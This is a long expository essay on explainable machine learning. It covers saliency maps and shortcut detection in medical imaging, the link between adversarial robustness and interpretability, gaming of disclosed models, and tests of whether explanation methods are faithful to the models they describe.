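The researchers' maps of tagged images did pick out the tag. They scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hand X-rays but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur, so even researchers who knew about the blur could not reliably find it in the maps. The maps also raised false alarms, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 even for sound models, which ignored the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, offers a reason: what explanations highlight depends more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how useful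 it is for the task.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
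|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people became more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model. Only those who had both TCAV and a warning rated the shortcut model below the middle.

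The warning matters because it tells people where to look. An engineer who suspects the tag can collect tagged X-rays, make maps for the class that the tag predicts, and check whether the maps highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across the tag by chance. If one X-ray in 100 has a tag, someone who inspects the maps of 20 random X-rays has an 82% chance of seeing no tag. On untagged images, the maps of the shortcut models gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

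The other two methods also depend on the user guessing what to look for. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of testing, and the ranking of training images points to the tag only if the user starts from a tagged X-ray. A blur is even harder to detect because, if a map highlights the background, the viewer still has to work out that the model is relying on the background's sharpness.

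Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute how Adebayo and colleagues measured success, showing that heat maps of pure noise could score 0.965 on the similarity measure, when perfect ones scored 1. In their own test, they trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model had the shortcut. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. But the classifier had learned from 140 models labelled as having or lacking that exact shortcut, and a hospital with one model and no suspected shortcut would have no such examples to train on.

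### Hiding the lungs

Saying where the proper evidence is is often easier than guessing what a shortcut might be. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used this to test networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They trained some networks on whole images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on images showing only the lungs. The mask either followed the outline of the lungs or was a rectangle, so that its shape did not reveal that outline.

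When a rectangle covered the lungs, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Models given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at a sample of images with the lungs hidden and identified 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

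This shows that shortcuts were available in the data, but a network trained on whole images might still not have used them. Sourget and colleagues therefore tested the networks trained on whole images on masked ones. For every condition, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. The comparison is imperfect because lungs cut out on a black background look very different from the training images, and the results improved when a rectangular cutout included the area around the lungs. Still, it suggests that the networks relied heavily on parts of the image outside the lungs.

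A heat map can't measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the lungs. It divides a single output among the pixels, and it may highlight the lungs even if the model would have given the same answer without them. Masking removes the lungs and measures how much accuracy is left across thousands of patients. It can also detect a signal that no one can see, such as noise from a particular scanner. Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP may miss such a shortcut because it explains one image at a time. They did use SHAP to find that some networks treated pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. But when they hid the lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. In that case, masking had shown that a problem existed, but neither method revealed what it was.

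Masking fails to reveal a shortcut that lies inside the relevant area. Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc. Networks trained without the disc scored close to guessing, as expected if the disc holds the evidence. The researchers then took a network trained on discs alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only. Its AUC rose from 0.78 to a perfect 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. A SHAP map that highlighted the disc would have seemed to show that the network relied on the right evidence.

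### Searching without a suspect

Several recent methods are meant to reduce the dependence on a person's guess. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of saliency maps by hand to find shortcuts, and proposes editing X-rays to see how a model responds. Another approach groups the maps of many images so that a person can inspect a few typical ones. In the hospital tag example, this could bring together the maps, one in every 100, that an engineer would probably miss.

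Even experts cannot see some shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team on networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The team compared maps for the disease with maps for the patient's sex or race, and found that the networks used cues to sex and race that people could not see in the scans. The comparison replaced visual inspection, but the researchers still had to decide to check for sex and race.

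*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to make that decision. The network being examined is trained to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, so the network can learn to detect the drain instead. The method splits the network's internal representation of each X-ray into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate patients with a collapsed lung from the rest. The language model then scores how spurious each feature is. Its instructions mention tubes and drains in one version, but only cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung in the other, which is closer to the situation of an engineer who does not already suspect the drains.

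Counterfactual images can expose faults that are hard to show on a heat map. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), some of the counterfactuals generated for photographs of blonde women showed blond men, which revealed that the classifier had linked hair colour with gender. The paper adds that feature attributions can miss other faults, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in an image, and that making a model larger does not by itself stop it from using shortcuts.

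### Suspicion and confirmation

Explanations have worked best when a person could see or name the shortcut, the cases under inspection contained it, and someone who knew the field was already looking for problems. Defenders of explanations can accept these limits and reply that a method that raises suspicions doesn't also have to confirm them. A doctor may order a biopsy because of a shadow on a scan without treating the shadow as proof of cancer. The COVID-19 study worked the same way: the maps highlighted the letters, and the swap showed that the letters mattered.

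*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) similarly treats a heat map as a measurement and the explanation as a hypothesis that someone draws from it, and argues that researchers rarely test the hypothesis. It proposes giving the hypothesis to a second AI model, which uses it to score patches of the image. If the scores don't match the black box's outputs, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

This is a good defence of explanations as a tool for developers, who can run such tests. But a follow-up test can only correct false alarms. Nobody runs one for a shortcut they never suspected, so normal-looking maps are weak evidence that a model is sound. A hospital that took such maps as sufficient and skipped the external test could end up less safe than one that had no maps and ran the test.

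The defence is also weaker for people who use a model in their daily work. A radiologist who sees a letter highlighted on a patient's X-ray usually cannot replace the letter and rerun the model. Similarly, a judge who notices an odd factor in the explanation of a defendant's score cannot change that factor and rerun the model unless the vendor allows it.

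## Does interpretability make a model harder to fool?

People can make a model fail on purpose by altering its inputs, and some researchers think that models people can understand are harder to fool in this way. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspect that progress on either robustness or interpretability will probably be progress on both. The evidence for such a link comes mostly from networks that process images, and nearly all of it is about training methods rather than explanations added after training.

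### Who would alter the inputs?

US medical billing offers the clearest motives for fooling a model. Doctors send insurers codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to question. Some doctors upcode, meaning they bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* gives estimates of all US health-care fraud in 2019 ranging from just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion.

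Some of this behaviour is not fraud. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association. The society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to avoid the code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. Doctors could instead bill for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get a particular answer from the insurer's system.

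People can even have a patient's welfare in mind when they try to fool a model. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer's risk model to refuse it. The doctor might word the record so that the model approves the prescription. They also imagine that if a regulator let an algorithm measure a drug's effect from scans, the drug company might alter the scans taken after treatment.

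Images can be altered in ways that nobody would notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three networks resembling leading medical ones, to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, and fooled all three. One network classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after an invisible change to the photograph. Even turning a photograph to a particular angle can fool some networks, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

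These attacks were demonstrations, and in 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such sophisticated attacks in health care, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical. He said that adversarial attacks were nowhere near the biggest concern about medical machine learning and ranked below changes in the patient population and confounded data. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease.

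In criminal justice, the easiest input to alter is an answer to a question, such as whether a defendant has a job. Unlike the change to the mole photograph, a false answer is an ordinary lie, and a court can check a claim about a job by calling the employer.

### Why maps and attacks use the same gradient

An attacker can use the gradient behind a saliency map to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Suppose an X-ray has 50,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel's gradient has a size of 0.001. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00001, which is negligible. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, moves it by 0.5. In general, if no pixel may change by more than ε, the score can move by about

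ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where *g₁* to *gₙ* are the gradients of the *n* pixels. The approximation holds as long as the gradients stay roughly constant over such a small change.

This suggests a defence, which is to train the network to have small gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez did so with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × (length of the error's gradient with respect to the inputs)²

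A larger penalty weight, λ, makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The researchers trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. They compared the penalty with adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to fool the network and then train it to classify them correctly.

The penalised networks held up best against images altered to fool another network, particularly when the alterations were large. They were still vulnerable when the attack used their own gradients. On images of house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave more protection than either method alone.

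The evidence that the penalised networks' gradients were more readable is weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged them by eye and wrote that they could not make any quantitative claims. In a pilot study, they also asked 11 people which digit each altered image most resembled. For handwritten digits, people agreed with the network's wrong answer on 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network, but on only 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. It seems that the attack more often had to make the image look like another digit to fool the penalised network.

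### Distance from the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put the link into mathematics. They define a model's robustness at an input as the distance to the nearest input that the model would classify differently. They define alignment as a measure of how closely the saliency map resembles the image:

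alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *g* is the gradient, *x · g* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*.

For the simplest kind of model, robustness and alignment are equal. A model with two inputs might, for example, compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and answer "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The input (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so the model answers "yes".

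1. To reach the boundary between "yes" and "no", the score has to fall by 10.
2. The score falls fastest in the direction directly opposite to the weights (3, 4). The length of the weights is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by 5.
3. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 units away, at the point (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Any other direction lowers the score more slowly and needs a longer step.
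4. The gradient of this score is simply the weights, (3, 4). The alignment is |2 × 3 + 1 × 4| / 5 = 10/5 = 2.

The input (2, −1) has the same length as (2, 1) but points in a very different direction from the weights. Its score is 2, so its robustness and alignment are both 2/5 = 0.4. Among inputs of the same length, the model is hardest to fool on those closest in direction to its weights.

The alignment and the distance to the boundary are no longer equal when the score has an offset. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the input (2, 1) scores 5 and is 1 unit from the boundary. The gradient is still (3, 4), so the alignment is still 2.

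Deep networks contain many offsets, and their gradients vary from one input to another. The gradient at an X-ray may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves once the image has been altered enough to reach the boundary. When there are more than two classes, another problem is that the saliency map uses the score of the predicted class, whereas the distance to the boundary depends on the gap between that score and the score of the closest competing class.

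Etmann and colleagues tested how well the relation between robustness and alignment holds. They trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths, some on handwritten digits and others on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On ImageNet, networks with a higher median robustness also had a higher median alignment, but they saw no correlation between the two across individual photographs within one network. Across the digit networks, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off, and within a network the two were closely correlated.

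They attribute the difference to how close each network is to a linear model. Recognising digits is easy enough for a nearly linear network, while classifying photographs requires a much less linear one. A hospital's X-ray network is probably more like the photograph classifier, so a radiologist should not take a clear map of one patient's X-ray as a sign that the network is hard to fool on that X-ray.

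Alignment is also only a rough measure of readability, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. If black pixels have the value 0, they add nothing to *x · g*, however strongly the map highlights them. In an image of a collapsed lung, the important evidence may be a dark area where air has replaced lung tissue. A map that correctly highlights this area could therefore have low alignment.

### From robust training to clearer maps

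Adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse saliency maps, in which a few pixels stand out and the rest are close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study networks with a single hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, and prove that as the amount of data and the size of the network grow and the permitted alterations shrink, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one with low complexity and a small average value of the sum |g₁| + … + |gₙ|. This sum limits how far an attacker can move the score.

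A small sum favours sparse maps. With two pixels, for example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a length of 5, but their sums are 7 and 5. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the score can move by up to 7ε in the first case and 5ε in the second, so training against this attack favours the gradient with a zero in it. If the attacker is limited by the overall distance between the original and altered images, the score can move equally far in both cases. In the experiments by Lunk and colleagues, training against this second kind of attack did not make the maps sparser.

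A sparse map therefore partly reflects the kind of attack the developers had in mind. It does not by itself show that the network uses the evidence a doctor would use. A network that relies on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray could have a very sparse map and also resist small alterations, because they would leave the tag legible.

The most direct medical test compared saliency maps with surgeons' judgement. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) adapted five robust networks and one ordinary network, all trained on ImageNet, to detect fractures in X-rays. They measured how much accuracy each network lost when attacked with small alterations to the images. Orthopaedic specialists marked the regions that mattered for the diagnosis on 69 X-rays, and the researchers counted how many of the marked points fell within the brightest 15% of each saliency map. A random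 map would cover about 15% of the points.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary X-rays | Accuracy under attack | Marked points covered by the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 60.9% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| Standard (ordinary training) | 93.5% | 0% | 25.8% |

All five robust networks matched the specialists better than the ordinary one. Najafi and colleagues suggest that a robust network has to rely on features that survive small alterations, such as edges and shapes, and that people rely on these too. Among the robust networks, however, the more robust ones did not always match the specialists better. The fourth most robust covered more points than the second and third, and it came first when the researchers counted only the brightest 5% of pixels.

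It is hard to be sure that robustness caused the improvement, because the networks differ in design as well as training, and the ordinary one was also the least accurate on unaltered X-rays. Only the last layer of each network was trained on X-rays, so the features behind these maps came from everyday photographs. The study also did not test whether the better maps helped anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

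Robust training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports results for networks trained on three collections of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5%. In a hospital, a similar loss would mean more wrong diagnoses every day in exchange for protection against attacks that may never happen. Lunk and colleagues, however, found that training against very small alterations gave sparser saliency maps with little loss of accuracy.

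In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the images. But on all three image collections, it also made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's outputs. In a hospital, two nearly identical X-rays could get almost the same scores but noticeably different maps. Adding a step that blurs the network's internal representation reduced the problem, though on CIFAR-10 the ratio of map change to output change fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for ordinary training. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy.

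These benefits may not extend to risk scores in criminal justice, which use tables of facts about a person. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that adversarial training often makes the features of image networks more interpretable, but that robust features in other kinds of data do not match patterns people recognise as they do in images. With those kinds of data, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. It can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, which would matter in court, where unequal error rates are already a concern.

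### From clearer maps to robustness

If robust training gives clearer maps, training a network to have clear maps might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They gave each training image a target map, rewarded the network when its gradient pointed in the same direction as the target, and penalised large gradients. The best target maps came from an adversarially trained network, and the researchers smoothed them to remove noise.

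These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to about 3% of the brightness range per pixel.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 25.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Matching maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Matching the same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.7% | 1.9% |
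| Matching maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 1.8% |

Matching clear maps made the network more robust. The comparison with shuffled maps shows that the content of the maps mattered, since both versions used the same penalty on gradient size. But the gain was smaller than with adversarial training, and it nearly disappeared when the maps came from an ordinary network. The maps from the robust network may simply have passed on information about which features survive an attack.

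Noack and colleagues argue that the new network did more than copy the robust one. Smoothing the maps, which still came from the same robust network, raised the new network's accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 14.3%. On handwritten digits, under the heaviest attack, the new network classified 11.5% of images correctly, compared with 5.5% for the robust network that supplied its maps. These results suggest that the clarity of the maps itself helps, at least a little. A cleaner test would use maps drawn by people, such as the fracture markings, instead of maps from a robust network. Noack and colleagues say they don't intend their method as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network to begin with.

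### Does disclosure help people to game a model?

Someone who knows which inputs a model uses also knows which ones to change to fool it. Finlayson and colleagues point out that developers of medical networks will probably publish their designs for transparency, which allows more targeted attacks. A counterfactual explanation gives even more help, because it describes a change that would have produced a different answer. By this reasoning, an inherently interpretable model could be the easiest of all to game. Anyone who can read the weights (3, 4) can see that changing the second input has more effect than changing the first by the same amount. Researchers have fooled logistic regression as well as deep networks, so a model's simplicity does not protect it.

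But secrecy has not stopped people from gaming models. According to the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, clinicians told Finlayson that insurers give them no formal feedback on why claims fail, yet they still find profitable combinations of codes by trial and error. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing. An attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute network, because an image that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data. The attacks on the three medical networks worked even without access to the target network.

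Keeping a model's formula secret makes gaming it slower and harder, but mostly for people who get only one try. A hospital that submits thousands of claims can learn from the rejections, while a defendant may be scored only once and has no way to experiment. Secrecy therefore does little to stop a billing department from exploiting a weakness, but it can stop someone like Glenn Rodriguez from showing that an error affected his score.

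How easily people can game a disclosed model depends mainly on whether they can fake its inputs. The Public Safety Assessment's weights are public, but its factors concern age, charges and court history, which a defendant cannot change by giving a different answer. When people can fake inputs, an institution can check them, and an explanation can show which to check first. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner captures it and comparing it with the fingerprint of the file the model receives. This would reveal later alterations, but not a photograph taken at a misleading angle.

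Institutions also want some of the changes people make to lower their scores. If a prisoner takes a course because it lowers a risk score, and the course does reduce reoffending, nobody has been cheated. The objection to disclosure is most convincing where inputs are easy to alter and hard to check, and where the same people get many attempts. This describes insurance claims much better than bail decisions.

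### Adding an explanation afterwards

Unlike the training methods described above, a post hoc explanation doesn't change a network's weights. The two-input model is 2 units from its boundary at (2, 1) whether or not anyone draws its saliency map, and an X-ray network that a small alteration can fool is just as easy to fool after a vendor adds heat maps to the screen.

Explanation maps may even make a model look more robust than it is. Many explanation methods average out noise in the gradient to make the map readable. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that this may hide a network's sensitivity to background pixels, which an attacker would exploit. A noisier map may therefore be more accurate for a fragile network.

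An explanation could still help if it showed that someone had tampered with an input. Najafi and colleagues observed that when they altered an X-ray, the maps of less robust networks shifted or became erratic. But a radiologist would usually see only the altered X-ray and have no original map for comparison. Attackers can also target the explanation. Cresswell describes alterations that greatly change the explanation but leave the model's prediction unchanged. A developer who finds a weakness through an explanation still has to retrain the network to remove it. If the retraining works, the radiologist may also get a clearer map.

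## Do explanations describe what the model computes?

A clear map helps a radiologist only if it matches what the network computes. Both arguments for post hoc explanations depend on this faithfulness, since with a false explanation a developer would look for the wrong fault and a defendant would get the wrong reasons. Nobody has the correct explanation of a large network to compare with, so most of the evidence about faithfulness is indirect. Researchers have found methods that contradict one another, maps that stay the same when the network's weights change, and explanations that change when almost nothing else has. They have also proved that some widely used feature attributions cannot settle questions that people use them to answer.

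### Methods that disagree

The toy risk score, 10 + 20a + 10p + 30ap, gives 70 points to a person under 25 with three or more prior arrests. Here are five explanations of that score.

| Method | Age | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference person 25 or over with few arrests | 35 | 25 |
| SHAP, reference person under 25 with few arrests | 0 | 40 |
| SHAP, reference person 25 or over with many arrests | 50 | 0 |
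| LIME, with more weight on closer variants | 40 | 30 |
| Gradient, treating both facts as quantities that can vary slightly | 50 | 40 |

The model and the person are the same in every row. The SHAP rows differ because SHAP gives no points to a fact that the person shares with the reference person. All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things. A judge who takes "age: 0" to mean that the model ignores age would be badly wrong.

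Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts occur in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers are not comparable across methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

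The researchers turned these habits into measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a defendant are prior arrests, age and time in jail, in that order, while another's are age, prior arrests and sex. The lists share two of three features, so their "feature agreement" is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so their "rank agreement" is 0.

One of their tests used data on 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. They trained a neural network to predict from seven features whether COMPAS had rated a person low or high risk, then explained the network's outputs with six methods. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven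 features. Two such lists always share at least three features, and lists drawn at random would share 71% on average.

Some of the disagreement was between two pairs of similar methods. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave similar results to Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the case and multiplies it by the distance between them. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, which makes sense because the first two measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, whereas the other two also account for the size of the input or its distance from the reference.

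Agreement also varied with the kind of data. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided the image into the same regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score every pixel separately, had a correlation of only 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose the version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation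 is most valuable when a model does something counterintuitive. Someone choosing between two explanations of a pneumonia model, who rejected the one in which asthma lowered the risk because it seemed implausible, would have missed the warning.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different methods give similar explanations, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This could spare a hospital from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it requires control over training, which a court using a vendor's model lacks. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can share a flaw.

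### Maps that barely depend on the network

Four years before the experiments with planted shortcuts, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test in which a researcher draws a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and draws the map again. The random weights contain nothing the network learned from data, so if the two maps look alike, the map cannot be showing what the network learned.

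The researchers replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, in networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without any training.

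With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the map. The shape remained because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, every background pixel has the value 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 whatever the network's weights are, and the digit's outline appears in the map of any network. A map of an X-ray made this way could trace the ribs simply because ribs are bright.

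A second test shuffled the labels in the training data instead of altering the weights. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffling, it contains no information about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

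Rudin describes a related problem, in which one network's maps for different answers are nearly identical. In one example, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute. Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct answer, so viewers can't compare it with the others.

There is some dispute about what the randomisation test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. Each image in its experiments contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map was visibly different from a random network's. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass this version of the test,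 which removes the original reason for preferring the gradient. Because the result depends on the task, a hospital should run the test on its own X-rays instead of relying on results from photographs.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image network and found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. The map may still give a wrong account of what those weights do.

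### Explanations that change too easily

Explanations can also be unstable, differing between similar cases or between two runs on the same case. Sometimes explanations of similar cases differ because the model's output changes abruptly. In the toy score, a person with many arrests drops from 70 points to 20 on turning 25, so an explanation that ranked age first the day before the birthday and left it out the day after would be right both times. A method that named age as the main reason for every score would be perfectly stable but often wrong, so stability is useful only alongside a check that the explanation matches the model.

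Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, tried to achieve both. Like Rudin, they worry about explanations that match a model's outputs by using the wrong input. Suppose a black box rates people as high risk if they are unemployed, and in the data everyone under 25 is unemployed and everyone else has a job. An explanation that mentions only age would match the black box perfectly on these data, but not in a county where some people under 25 have jobs.

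Their method, ROPE, looks for such failures in advance. It fits a simple model *E* to the black box *B* by minimising

the average over people *x* of the largest mismatch between E(x + δ) and B(x + δ)

where δ is any permitted change to the person's inputs. The permitted changes affect only a few inputs and have a limited size. For a linear explanation, the procedure repeats three steps.

1. Take a person from the data.
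2. Estimate which permitted change makes the explanation and the black box disagree most.
3. Adjust the explanation to reduce that disagreement.

This applies adversarial training to the explanation instead of the model. In the example, it would change a young person's data from unemployed to employed without changing their age, which would show that the explanation based on age is wrong.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states and 22,000 patients, some with diabetes, in two Californian counties. They built explanations of a neural network using data from one place and checked them in the other. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the explanation and the network gave the same answer. To calculate this for LIME and SHAP, the researchers combined several explanations from each method into one that covered everybody.

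| Explanation | Bail, first state | Bail, second state | Health, first county | Health, second county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% | 64% | 81% | 69% |
| SHAP | 76% | 66% | 83% | 68% |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 64% | 61% | 73% | 69% |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 82% | 77% | 84% | 78% |

The version of ROPE with several sets of rules, each for a different group of people, matched the network best in all four columns. The version with a single set lost little fidelity in the new place, but it matched the network less well to begin with. Even the best explanation disagreed with the network on 23% of defendants in the second state. Rudin objects that, with error rates like these, a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong.

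Two further tests measured more than whether the explanations matched the black box's outputs. In the first, the "black box" was a logistic regression trained on the bail data, so the researchers knew its true weights. ROPE's weights were about 38% closer to them than those of LIME or SHAP. In the second, the researchers added a little noise to artificial data and rebuilt each explanation. ROPE's explanations before and after the change were 18% to 21% more alike than those of the other methods.

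ROPE leaves open how far to trust any single number. LIME estimates its weights from a random sample of variants, so they have a margin of error, as an opinion poll does, but LIME does not report one. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, describe a method called EAGLE that does. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but uses Bayesian statistics to give each feature a range of likely weights as well as a best estimate. It also chooses its variants more carefully. From a pool of 1,000 candidates, it picks those with the highest value of

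closeness to the case × current uncertainty about the weights in that direction

runs the black box on them, updates the weights and repeats. Some earlier methods also reported ranges, but Chugh and colleagues found that EAGLE needed fewer runs of the black box than one of these, BayesLIME, to reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

To measure stability, they explained each case several times and compared the top five features, dividing the number of features that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. On COMPAS data, EAGLE averaged 0.80, LIME 0.77, and Tilia, which uses a small decision tree instead of a weighted sum, 0.83. EAGLE's gain over LIME was larger on German credit records, at 0.78 to 0.65. On the COMPAS data, EAGLE took about eight seconds to produce an explanation with 500 variants, while LIME took about a tenth of a second.

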